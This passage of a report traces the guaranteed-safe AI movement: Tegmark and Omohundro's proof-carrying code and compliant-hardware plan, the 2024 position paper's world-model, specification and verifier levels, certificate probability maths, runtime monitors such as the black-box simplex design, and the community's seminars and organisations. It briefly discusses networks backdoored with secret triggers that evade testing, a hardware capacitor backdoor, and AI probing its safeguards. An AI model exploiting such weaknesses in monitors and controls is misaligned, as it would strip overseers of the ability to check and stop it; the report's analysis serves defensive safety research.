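Tegmark had helped start the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, as The Decoder noted when his paper with Omohundro appeared. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) assumes that malicious people will get hold of powerful AI, partly because anyone can download and alter open models. Tegmark and Omohundro want protection that works whether or not the AI is aligned. In a December 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described the aim as making harm impossible under the laws of physics.

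The basic component is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Someone who wants to run programs from untrusted sources publishes a rule, for instance that a program must never read memory outside its own area. The program's author sends the program with a proof that it obeys the rule. The recipient's checker derives from the code what must be proved, and lets the program run only if the proof establishes it. For example, if the program reads entry i of a table whose entries are numbered 0 to 99, the proof must show that i is within that range whenever the read happens. If an attacker alters the code, either the proof no longer fits and the checker rejects the program, or the altered program still obeys the rule.

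Necula originally applied the method to fairly simple rules about how programs handle data. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to far more complex requirements, and eventually to whole AI systems. People would write the specifications, with AI's help, and AI would do almost everything else.

Tegmark and Omohundro regarded finding a proof as a search problem in which the number of candidates grows exponentially with the proof's length. Splitting a proof in half makes the search much easier. If every extra line doubles the possibilities, a 40-line proof has about a trillion candidates, while two 20-line halves have about two million between them. Splitting requires guessing the right halfway point, and they expected language models to become good at that. The AI-written proofs behind lean-zip suggest that their optimism about this part was justified.

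A proof requirement offers no protection if an attacker can use a machine that doesn't enforce it, so Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that run only programs with a valid proof. Secure hardware would also check compliance before a drone takes off or a DNA synthesiser starts work. Governments would require all makers of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in these checks. Nuclear weapons and biological laboratories come first on their list, followed by AI chips and the factories that make them. The chips could also need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working, so that a regulator could shut down an AI by withholding them.

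This is the least developed part of the plan. Tegmark and Omohundro list a theory of provably compliant hardware, trustworthy sensors and reliable tamper detection as problems for future researchers. They also mention a known attack in which someone hides a tiny capacitor on a chip, and a rare instruction charges it until it opens a backdoor. A proof about the chip's logic would miss the capacitor because it isn't part of the logic, just as a proof from a circuit diagram misses rowhammer. They propose protecting the factory and making chips easier to inspect, so the guarantee also depends on the factory and the inspectors.

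### Turning learned skills into code

Dalrymple hoped to train neural networks that a verifier could check. Tegmark and Omohundro think the workings of language models are far too messy for that, and expect that most proof-carrying code will not be neural networks. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they are easy to train. A small change to a network's parameters usually makes a small change to its performance, so training can improve it gradually. A search through ordinary programs can't rely on such gradual improvement. They argue that once a network has learned a skill, verified code could perform it just as well.

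One route is for an AI to write down what it knows, as a physicist can write equations for falling objects. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that this may require human-level intelligence, in which case the method might arrive too late. In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectured that a network can extract a larger share of its knowledge as it becomes more intelligent. If so, the method will work best on the most dangerous systems, but people will have to control those systems during the extraction.

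The other route is for interpretability researchers, or another AI, to recover the algorithm from inside the network. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest testing this on cases where the algorithm is already known, for example by training a network on unsorted and sorted lists and trying to recover the sorting algorithm.

Sorting is a favourable case because a short program for it exists and a sorted list is easy to define exactly. There may be no short program for recognising a face or translating a novel, and even if someone extracted one, there would be no agreed specification to verify it against. As evidence that conventional code can compete with neural networks, Tegmark and Omohundro cite its advantage in tasks such as interpolating functions of a few variables, but such tasks are very different from translation.

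### Does every safe system have a proof?

The paper's subtitle calls provable safety the only path to controllable AI, and part of the argument rests on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro say that because a computer has finitely many states, a safety property with no proof must have some way to fail, and a powerful AI may find it. Omohundro later went further in an online discussion, claiming that by Gödel's theorem any safety property that holds for a system has a formal proof.

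The theorem applies to first-order logic, the usual language for stating axioms. Logicians call any structure in which all the axioms are true a "model" of those axioms, which is a different use of the word from the engineer's. If a statement φ is true in every model of the axioms T, then a proof of φ from T exists:

if T ⊨ φ, then T ⊢ φ

Here ⊨ means "true in every model" and ⊢ means "provable". So a statement with no proof is false in at least one model, but that model may not be the real world.

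In the tank example, suppose the real valve always removes 15 centimetres per step, so the tank never overflows, but the engineer's axioms specify only that it removes between 5 and 15. These axioms don't prove that the tank is safe, because they are also true of the silted tank, which does overflow. The tank is therefore safe without a proof, and no adversary can make it overflow without tampering with the valve. An axiom that the valve always removes 15 centimetres would supply the proof, but somebody has to find out whether that axiom is true, which logic can't do. Einstein made the general point in a 1921 lecture, quoted in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that mathematical laws are certain only insofar as they don't refer to reality.

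Even full knowledge of a program may not be enough to prove what it will do. Suppose a program works through all possible proofs from the standard axioms of arithmetic and opens a floodgate if it ever derives 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the gate never opens, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms cannot prove this. This doesn't contradict the completeness theorem, because the axioms also have models containing extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In some of these models the gate opens, but at a step numbered by one of the extra "numbers", which no actual run of the program will ever reach.

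*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses related reasoning to show that if an AI never makes a false claim, and people assume that it never does, it can't solve some program-verification tasks that a human easily can. This means either design would cover fewer tasks, but it wouldn't be less safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro's point about finite computers does deal with the floodgate case, because the floodgate's program needs unlimited memory. If a machine has finitely many states and the axioms describe it completely, going through all the states will show whether it can reach a bad one, and the record of that search is a proof. This doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem. The proof may be hopelessly long, since one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. An invariant may shorten it enormously, as it does for the tank, but the theorem doesn't guarantee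 a short proof. The argument also doesn't cover what happens outside the computer.

For the physical world, Omohundro relied on the laws of physics. He argued that they predict experiments under everyday conditions very accurately, and that engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify. A proof about a real system also needs axioms about its present condition, such as whether a particular valve has silt in it, and these come from sensors, inspections and service records. It needs simplified equations too, because nobody can calculate a tank's behaviour from its atoms, and Tegmark and Omohundro count bounding the resulting errors among the unsolved problems. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), worried that the next revision of physics might make a safety proof irrelevant, but undetected faults such as silt are probably a more pressing problem.

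The argument still contains sound engineering advice. A complicated system is unlikely to be secure against a capable attacker by accident, so its designers ought to be able to explain why it is secure. Turning that explanation into a proof may expose mistakes. This is a good reason to build systems with verification in mind, but it doesn't establish that verification is the only path.

### The two designs compared

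| | Dalrymple's ARIA design | Tegmark and Omohundro's design |
|---|---|---|
| What people must trust | The world model, the specification, the people who audit both, and the proof checker | The specification, the proof checker, and hardware and sensors that resist tampering |
| What the proofs establish | The probability of specified harm stays below a limit in every modelled environment | A program meets its specification, and hardware refuses programs or actions without proof |
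| What AI must be able to do | Help write world models at near-human level, find certificates, and train networks that a verifier can handle | Write programs and proofs automatically, and turn learned skills into ordinary code |

Tegmark and Omohundro can start with easier problems than Dalrymple. A specification that nobody can log in without valid credentials requires no model of the weather or human behaviour, and meeting it would be useful even if the rest of the plan failed. But as they move from software to drones and laboratories, they also need a description of the physical world, and they face much the same difficulty as Dalrymple.

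Dalrymple's design works better than Tegmark and Omohundro's when few people cooperate. An electricity company could use a certified controller and get whatever protection the certificate offered, regardless of what its competitors did. Tegmark and Omohundro's protection against misuse depends on nearly every manufacturer taking part, because chips that require proofs do little to stop an attacker who can buy one that doesn't.

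## May 2024: the position paper and its three-part architecture

In November 2023, two months after Tegmark and Omohundro published their plan, Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Tegmark, Dalrymple, Bengio and Russell realised how similar their research plans were. In the acknowledgements to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they call this realisation a key cause of the paper.

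### The workshop and the authors

Ben Goldhaber, who worked at FAR AI, a nonprofit that helps new safety research get started, coordinated the project with Nora Ammann. They discussed its history in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, where Goldhaber mentioned a series of workshops. FAR AI held one in Berkeley on 19 April 2024, and its event page, *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* (2024), describes the position paper as the result. The paper came out less than three weeks later, on 9 May, so some of the drafting probably began before the workshop.

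According to FAR AI, the scientists had "independently converged" on the same ideas. Goldhaber said "to some extent independently", which fits the history better because Tegmark and Omohundro had already written a paper together, Jeannette Wing had drawn on Seshia's work, and Dalrymple had taken his starting point from Drexler.

Dalrymple and the Oxford researcher Joar Skalse were the lead authors. The acknowledgements list six core authors (Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Seshia, Omohundro and Szegedy) and nine contributors. The affiliations below come from the paper. The fields are approximate, since several authors work in more than one.

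| Main field | Authors and affiliations |
|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | Yoshua Bengio (Mila and University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (UC Berkeley), Joar Skalse (Oxford), Christian Szegedy (xAI), Steve Omohundro (Beneficial AI Research) |
| Formal methods | Sanjit Seshia (UC Berkeley), Clark Barrett (Stanford), Alessandro Abate (Oxford), Jeannette Wing (Columbia) |
| Logic and causality | Joe Halpern (Cornell) |
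| Cognitive science and probabilistic modelling | Joshua Tenenbaum (MIT), Tan Zhi-Xuan (MIT) |
| Physics and machine learning | Max Tegmark (MIT) |
| Robotics | Ding Zhao (Carnegie Mellon) |
| Research funding and organisation | David Dalrymple (ARIA), Ben Goldhaber (FAR AI), Nora Ammann (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) |

Twelve of the seventeen authors worked at universities or university-linked institutes, and one, Szegedy, worked at a frontier laboratory. The authors also thank several people for feedback, including Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Ammann later answered the paper's critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where she counted Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* as one of the two most substantive critiques.

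### Why the authors thought testing was not enough

Dalrymple and colleagues begin by noting that testers can miss things, as OpenAI's did with ChatGPT. More testing would help with that, but they also describe problems that it may not solve.

One problem is that somebody might deliberately train a network to misbehave only when it receives a secret trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences, and random testing has almost no chance of finding the right one. Another problem is that attackers search for dangerous inputs that ordinary users may rarely type, and they may be better at finding them than the testers were.

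The authors also expect powerful AI to change the conditions in which it operates. An AI that transforms an industry, for example, will create situations that nobody has tested. They therefore advise developers to assume that this will happen. In their view, guarantees based on an explicit model become increasingly important from Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 upwards. Level 3 covers systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy.

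"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" cites bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the paper's claim that theory can make a dangerous technology dependable. But an AI system, unlike the forces on a bridge, could search for weaknesses in its safeguards, and bridge engineers already had reliable mechanics to build on.

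These are good arguments against relying on tests alone, but they don't show that a model-based guarantee will do better. Such a guarantee replaces the assumption that real conditions resemble the test conditions with the assumption that the model includes the real conditions. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that a written model at least lets outsiders see the assumption and challenge it. The paper also supports continued testing as one part of a portfolio of methods.

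### The definition and its levels

The paper's definition of GSAI sets conditions on each of the three components. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to provide a quantitative guarantee. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, with a sound overapproximation where feasible.

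The definition doesn't restrict how developers build the AI, so it can be an ordinary neural network that nobody understands. Ammann described the three components as a "verification gate". The AI proposes an action or a policy, which takes effect only if the verifier accepts it.

Each component has a scale that ranks the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The scales have different lengths, and Level 5 on one is not equivalent to Level 5 on another.

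| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they trust | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
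| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in all possible worlds | AI-written, from parts that people have audited | The same search, also using the AI's internal states |
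| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive safety properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known measure of what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

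A guarantee is no better than its weakest component. Combining a Level 9 verifier with a Level 1 world model, though possible in principle, would produce a rigorous proof about a simulator that may be wrong.

### The world model

Without a world model, a verifier can check only how the AI's outputs depend on its inputs. In the water tank example at the start of this report, it could show that the controller opens the valve whenever the reading is above 80. To show that the tank doesn't overflow, it would also need a description of what happens to the water afterwards.

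Suppose the tank's owner trains a neural network on years of readings to predict the next water level. This Level 1 model may predict well on ordinary days, but nobody can see what assumptions about silt it contains. For Level 3, an AI might draft equations for the inflow, the valve and the build-up of silt, with a range of probabilities for each, and hydraulic engineers would check every line. Level 4 would also require a proof that the equations allow everything that the laws of physics allow.

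At Level 5, the property must hold whatever the world is like. A theorem that a sorting program always returns its list in order comes close to this level, provided the computer works correctly. One system can also mix levels, using strict models of its own hardware and looser models of the society around it.

Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers build by hand, such as those for aeroplane controllers, at Level 4 or 5. This rating seems generous. Human experts have audited such models, which is the test for Level 3, but connecting one to fundamental physics by proof would take much more work.

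*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* predicts that AI will do much of the modelling of complicated environments. A language model could write probabilistic programs, which contain random choices, so running one many times shows the range of possible outcomes. Bengio's approach is to train a network to sample scientific theories in proportion to their probability given the data. If two theories fit the data almost equally well, the verifier can test the policy against both, not just the more probable one.

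People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to a human-level AI. They propose a model that lists what a person might do, without probabilities if necessary, instead of predicting what the person will do. The policy must then be safe in every case. This again raises the problem that Seshia and colleagues described with rush-hour traffic. If any pedestrian might step off the kerb at any moment, a self-driving car may be able to meet this requirement only by crawling past every pavement.

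The authors argue that writing down how a world works, in a separate model, may be easier than understanding the reasoning of an AI that is good at acting in it. They compare the rules of chess, which fit on a page, with a program that plays chess well, which may be enormously complicated. They accept that people will have to learn from experience which is easier in a given field.

### The safety specification

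A specification must be something an AI can satisfy completely, such as "keep the water at or below 100 centimetres". Dalrymple and colleagues insist on this so that the AI faces no further pressure to optimise once it has met the specification. "Store as much water as possible" doesn't qualify, because an AI pursuing it always has a reason to go further.

At Level 2, the tank's owner might write "don't cause floods" and let a language model decide what counts as a flood. The 100-centimetre limit is at Level 3. At Level 4, the specification might be that the valve never opens while a person is in the outflow channel, with an image-recognition network deciding what counts as a person. The logic is exact, but a proof can't reveal the network's mistakes.

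A Level 6 specification would cover harm in general, and the paper's appendix offers a definition of harm as a starting point. In that definition, the world model gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and sets a default value for the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome valued below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one.

Suppose a dry cellar is worth 0.8, which is also the default value, and a flooded one is worth 0.2. If the controller opens the valve and floods a cellar that would otherwise have stayed dry, it causes harm. If heavy rain would have flooded the cellar whatever the controller did, the controller causes no harm. If the tank overflows into the cellar and the controller could have prevented this by opening the valve but did nothing, its inaction causes harm.

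That last verdict differs from Dalrymple's example in his ARIA thesis, which compares the AI's behaviour with what would have happened if it had done nothing. By that standard, inaction can never be harmful. Both definitions are precise and sound reasonable, but they give different results for the flooded cellar. The appendix's definition also requires somebody to choose the default. The authors describe applying it in a complex world model as, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

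An easier proxy for harm may fail when an AI optimizes for it. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A capable planner searches over many possible actions, so it is likely to find some that satisfy the proxy but not the real aim. The paper suggests using AI to look for such cases before deployment, for instance by generating situations where two draft specifications give different answers.

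### The verifier

Most levels on the verifier scale are tests. A few trial fillings of the tank would be at Level 1. At Level 5, an automated tool would monitor the controller's internal states and choose inflow sequences that push it into new ones. The two-case proof that the tank never overflows is at Level 10 because anyone can read it.

A Level 6 search would find every failure if it ran forever, but nobody can tell after a month how much remains unchecked. At Level 8, the operator knows how much remains. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need Level 8 or above, but their definition of GSAI also accepts guarantees that hold only in the limit. The proponents later disagreed over how much certainty to promise.

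Proofs about even fairly simple software take a great deal of specialised work, which the authors hope to automate. They describe a training method that Szegedy proposed in 2020:

1. Language models extract theorems and definitions from the mathematical literature and translate them into a formal language.
2. Another AI tries to prove the translated theorems, and proof-checking software judges the results.
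3. If a translated theorem has a proof, and helps to prove other theorems as the original did, the translator learns from it as a correct translation.
4. The prover learns from its own successful proofs, and the cycle repeats with both systems slightly better.

A statement can be provable and useful without matching exactly what the mathematician meant, so translation errors could still enter the training data. However, an AI trained this way would interact only with a theorem prover and learn only mathematics and computer science, which the authors think would limit its ability to seek power.

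### What a guarantee promises

The appendix states the definition mathematically. A policy π gives the probability of each possible next action, based on what the AI has observed and done so far. A world model m takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier calculates or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the number falls within a permitted range.

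If the number is the probability of a violation, a guarantee over a set M of admitted world models has this form:

for every m in M, the probability of a violation under π in m is at most ε

Dalrymple's ARIA thesis uses the same form. To see what it means in practice, suppose that a controller has a certificate with ε equal to one in a million per hour. A year has 8,760 hours. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, so the probability of a violation during the year is at most:

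8,760 × 0.000001 = 0.00876, or about 0.9%

The union bound doesn't require the hours to be independent, and assuming independence would only lower the maximum from 0.876% to 0.872%. But if each hourly certificate assumes that the hour starts in a permitted state, the verifier must also count ending an hour outside the permitted states as a violation. Otherwise the next hour's certificate may not apply.

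The figure also grows with the number of machines. A thousand controllers run for a total of 8.76 million hours a year, and their hourly bounds add up to 8.76. A probability can't exceed 1, so the union bound no longer gives information about whether a violation will happen. To bring the figure for the whole fleet back to about 0.9%, each controller would need an hourly bound of one in a billion.

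All of this assumes that the true dynamics are in M. If they are not, the certificate gives no bound. Suppose every model in M puts the probability of a valve jamming at no more than one in a million per hour, but silt has raised the real probability to one in 10,000, and every jam causes an overflow. The chance of an overflow within a year is then about 58%.

An operator who has doubts about M can include them in the calculation. If the probability that the truth lies outside M is q, then the overall probability of a violation in a year is at most:

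(1 − q) × 0.00876 + q

With q at 5%, the total is about 5.8%. Improving the certificate a thousandfold, to one in a billion per hour, lowers the total only to about 5.0%. Beyond a certain point, tightening the proofs does little good unless somebody also improves the model. Engineers also have to estimate q from experience, which may be scarce for a new kind of AI.

The position paper's calculation, (1 − ε)ⁿ, covers a slightly different case. In it, ε is the chance that the model goes wrong at any one step. This suits occasional surprises, but a mistaken belief about the valve is wrong at every step from the start.

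### Running a certified system

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several safeguards for deployment, and Ammann said in the interview that not all the authors would emphasise them equally.

One approach is to limit how long a certificate lasts. The AI runs for a fixed period, and if the verifier hasn't approved it again by the end, it shuts down or switches to a safe mode. A shorter period is easier to verify because less can happen in it, but the next approval has to be ready sooner. Renewal also lets engineers start each proof from fresh measurements, but it doesn't stop the risks from adding up across periods, as the union bound shows.

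Another safeguard is a runtime monitor, like the one that would catch the silted valve before the overflow. Rare, sudden failures are harder to catch. If a valve jams once in 10,000 hours, when the model allows for only once in a million, it still works normally almost all the time, so the monitor has nothing to detect until the valve jams.

If the monitor raises an alarm, something has to take over, since nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car. The paper therefore calls for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In its example, the car meets its full specification in a listed set of scenarios. Outside those scenarios, a backup meets a smaller specification based on weaker assumptions about the road.

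Ammann proposed the black-box simplex design as one way to organise this. It resembles the action-by-action checks in Dalrymple's ARIA thesis, and it comes from Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, where CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines that software controls. The older simplex design pairs an untrusted advanced controller with a simpler backup that engineers have verified in advance. In the black-box version, engineers verify neither. At each step:

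1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands that are meant to bring the machine to safety afterwards.
3. A decision module checks the whole sequence against a model of the machine. It accepts the sequence only if the machine stays safe throughout, and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever.
4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

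The advanced controller doesn't have to be safe itself, as long as it keeps the machine recoverable, meaning that some safe sequence still exists after its command. Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that the machine is always safe, whatever either controller does. The machine starts with a safe sequence in storage, and the decision module replaces a stored sequence only with another safe one. The proof requires a correct decision module and an accurate model. A module that rejected every new proposal would also be safe, so the researchers separately prove that good controllers can keep control.

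They tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The backup controller used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones. With three aircraft, that system alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, inside the 500-foot limit for a near collision. When the decision module enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft moved in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

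A margin of half a foot is enough in a simulation, but a real aircraft that turned slightly more slowly than the model would break the limit. In a separate test with simulated robots, the researchers allowed for sensor errors and disturbances, and the extra calculation took about two milliseconds.

Ammann concluded from this design that short-term checks can provide long-term safety, so critics need not worry if proofs cover only the near future. This is right when the system can quickly reach a permanently safe state. A car can stop at the roadside, and the simulated aircraft could fly in circles. The equivalent is less clear for an AI that has sent an email or released a program on the internet, because no later command can undo that. For such actions, checking that the system is recoverable may be as hard as checking that it is safe.

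### How far existing uses support the case

Dalrymple and colleagues cite working systems as evidence that their approach is feasible. These systems vary widely in how closely they resemble the general case, which is a highly capable, untrusted AI acting in an open environment under a broad safety specification.

The closest match to the architecture is in automated control. Engineers have proved that robots have a given probability of avoiding collisions, and that drones will stay within a safe region. These systems have a model of the surroundings, a specification and a verifier, so the combination is well established. But the specification is typically a distance or a region of space, at Level 3 on the paper's scale, and deception by the controller is not a concern.

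Controllers for aeroplanes and self-driving cars are further evidence that hand-built world models can work. The paper limits this claim to settings that engineers know well or can control. An aeroplane's motion follows equations with a manageable number of variables, such as the 16 per aircraft in the F-16 model. Cars are more relevant because they move among people, whose behaviour nobody can write an equation for. That may be why the car in the paper's example has to fall back on a smaller specification when something unexpected happens.

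Code translation also resembles the general case in that an untrusted language model writes a program in a new language, and a verifier checks that it does the same as the old one. According to the authors, researchers have done this for some simple programs, in which functions return results and change nothing else. The old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to define safety from scratch, and the physical world hardly matters. Proofs about medical-device software also cover mainly the software, though a mistake in it can injure a patient.

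The paper also mentions simulators of epidemics and particle physics, which show that scientists can model complicated things. But a simulator that gives useful forecasts is still far from a sound overapproximation.

In her reply to critics, Ammann added the examples of railways, the verified seL4 kernel and a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. The robot learned entirely in simulation. Its designers approximated the soft rubber of the bat, the hardest thing to model, with three extra springs, and this was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that the approximation has no certified error bound. The success of such a simple model is encouraging, but a robot can misjudge one ball in fifty and still win the match. Certifying an error rate of one in a million requires a much better model of the rubber.

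The paper also sketches eight applications, each with a specification, a world model and an AI system. For code translation and self-driving cars, the authors point to tools that already do part of the work. They cite no working system for the other six: household robots, medical diagnosis, data-centre management, rewriting old software without bugs, screening DNA orders, and stabilising the climate. Some of the specifications restate the problem. For example, the household robot has to ensure that no harm comes to humans, but someone would still need to formalise that phrase.

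Ammann later recommended the approach for the same kind of well-understood, non-chaotic problems that Dalrymple proposed in his ARIA thesis. By that standard, the climate is a poor place to start. She added supply chains to his example of an electricity grid, and ruled out chatbots.

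## 2024 to 2026: the summit, seminars, newsletter and organisations

A monthly online seminar on guaranteed-safe AI started a month before the position paper came out in May 2024. The seminar, a newsletter, a public mailing list and a few small organisations expanded the group of authors into a network that outsiders could join. Their dated records give a rough idea of how many people took part.

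### The seminar

Orpheus Lummis, founder of the small Canadian nonprofit Horizon Omega, began the series in April 2024 as the Provably Safe AI Seminars. Lummis soon widened its scope and changed "Provably" to "Guaranteed" in the name. Each session lasts an hour and is half discussion, and the recordings go on YouTube.

The series had fourteen talks in 2024 and 2025. Bengio, Omohundro, Barrett and Tan Zhi-Xuan, who co-wrote the position paper, gave four of them. Among the other speakers, Louis Jaburi explained how interpretability research can help prove a lower bound on a neural network's accuracy. Agustín Martinez Suñé, at Oxford, proposed using traditional planning software to make language-model agents safer. Benjamin Plaut, at Berkeley, studied AI systems that ask for help when a mistake might be irreversible.

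The figures below come from two annual reviews, Lummis (2024), in *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2024 review*, and Horizon Omega's *HΩ 2025 Review*.

| | April to December 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | 8 | 6 |
| Subscribers at the end of the year | about 230 | 289 |
| Registrations | about 490 | 249 |
| Registrations per talk | about 61 | about 42 |

Subscribers rose by a quarter while registrations per talk fell by about a third. The subscriber total is a poor guide to current interest, because people who lose interest often don't unsubscribe. Registrations count a regular attender once for every talk and include many people who never turn up. Lummis's funding appeal, Manifund's *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2026*, gives more useful numbers: 15 to 25 people took part live, and a recording got 80 to 200 views in its first 90 days. The 2024 recordings had about 900 views and 76 hours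 of watch time, an average of five minutes per view for an hour-long session.

The number of talks probably reflects how much time Lummis had rather than how much research there was to present. An accident stopped the series for two months in 2024. Lummis had planned twelve seminars for 2025, according to Manifund's *Non-profit facilitating progress in AI safety R&D through events*, but Horizon Omega relied on volunteers that year and held six. The plans for 2025 also included a debate between proponents and critics, which was still listed as a plan in the appeal for 2026.

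Attendance figures also don't measure how much the series mattered to the people who came. In support of the appeal, one scientist who had moved into AI safety from another field wrote that other talk series and training programmes included little about GSAI, and that this made the seminar a crucial anchor point.

### The newsletter and the mailing list

Quinn Dougherty published the first issue of *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* in July 2024, using a title Omohundro had suggested. In 2021, Dougherty had doubted that verification tools could do much about existential risk from AI. Dougherty explained that those doubts were about the stronger claim that people could capture alignment in a specification and prove an AI correct. Dougherty found GSAI more attractive because it treated safety as a matter of degree, to which each imperfect layer of defence adds something. Engineers call this the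 Swiss cheese model, because the holes in one layer are usually covered by another.

The newsletter was friendly to the coalition but also criticised it. The first issue said that the position papers needed a roadmap, ideally with estimates of how many people each step would take. It also called the proposal behind the next month's seminar "pretty pie-in-the-sky".

Dougherty also ran a monthly paper club. For October 2024 it chose a paper on "self-proving" models, which are trained to give an answer together with evidence that a separate verifier will accept. The researchers had tried this on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For example, the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6. To verify this, it is enough to check that 6 divides both and that 18 − 12 = 6, because any number that divides 12 and 18 must also divide their difference. The model may still fail on some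 inputs, but the verifier has only a small chance of accepting a wrong answer. In the September 2024 issue, Dougherty said the idea would appeal to people in GSAI who wanted assurance about neural networks themselves, while others wanted it only for the code that AI writes. Extending it beyond toy problems would take a long time.

Nine issues of the newsletter appeared under its original title. They were monthly until October 2024 and then came every two months, and a single issue covered July to October 2025. The schedule depended on one writer's time, so it is not a measure of readership. Votes and comments on reposts to LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often debate, give a hint. By spring 2025, the four most recent issues had between 6 and 17 points each from readers' votes and one comment in total, according to Dougherty's post list. A sceptical 2023 post about mistakes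 in basing an alignment strategy on formal proof had 63 points and 18 comments. News round-ups give readers less to argue about, so the gap may be weak evidence about interest in GSAI.

In September 2025, the archive of the public mailing list, a Google group called guaranteed-safe-ai, held 219 threads. Only 30 of them had any messages after 24 October 2024, which is fewer than three a month. The other 189 would average more than eight a month even if the group had opened at the start of 2023, before the name GSAI existed, so its busiest period was clearly over by late 2024.

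Lummis, Dougherty and Atlas Computing founder Evan Miyazono started 20 of the latest 30 threads, and only six of the 30 had messages from more than one person. Many were announcements, some of them for other organisations' events. In March 2025, Dougherty recommended an essay on AI tools for existential security that needed only "a little nudging" to support GSAI. The post got 27 views on the group's website and no replies. But subscribers can read messages by email without posting, and people who know each other can talk elsewhere. The archive is therefore good evidence that few people used the list for discussion, but weak evidence of how many followed the subject.

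### Atlas Computing and its partners

Atlas Computing, a research nonprofit, did the most to supply the roadmap that Dougherty wanted. In *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2024) described the group's aim as popularising "provable safety properties". Atlas wanted to show that AI can have quantitative guarantees in limited domains, as other engineered products do. If AI systems with such guarantees proved easy and rewarding to build, researchers might work on them instead of riskier general capabilities.

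Atlas wrote its roadmap with the Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation. Lin (2024), in *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis*, called formal verification "our best bet" for protecting society's technical systems from attack, whether by people or with AI's help. Lin also favoured software that is correct by construction, meaning that the way it is written ensures it meets its specification. A language model instead writes code one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and someone has to check it afterwards. In July 2024 Miyazono released a report on AI tools that would make formal-methods specialists much more productive, and commissioned Topos to build prototypes for the rest of the year. The roadmap covered verified software but not the world model, the harder part of the position paper.

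In 2025 Atlas concentrated on specifications. It began prototyping tools that turn plain-language descriptions of cryptography into formal statements, and worked on a "Specification IDE", a program for writing and checking specifications. Atlas treated validating specifications, which proof checkers can't do, as a separate task.

By April 2025 Atlas had agreed to share this work with the Beneficial AI Foundation, with Atlas producing and validating the specifications and the foundation verifying that code met them. The foundation also funded the field, and in the newsletter's January–February 2025 issue Dougherty called its money and ARIA's a good start.

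The Quantitative Safety AI Initiative left a much smaller public record. By July 2024, when Dougherty reported its launch, it had a website and was advertising for a research engineer to work mostly on Tegmark and Omohundro's proposals. All its research leads had signed the position paper except Dawn Song, a computer-security researcher at Berkeley. Song spoke at the summit eight months later, but neither the summit's page nor the titles of the mailing list's latest 30 threads mention the initiative. It may have continued quietly or never become more than a plan.

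### The San Francisco summit

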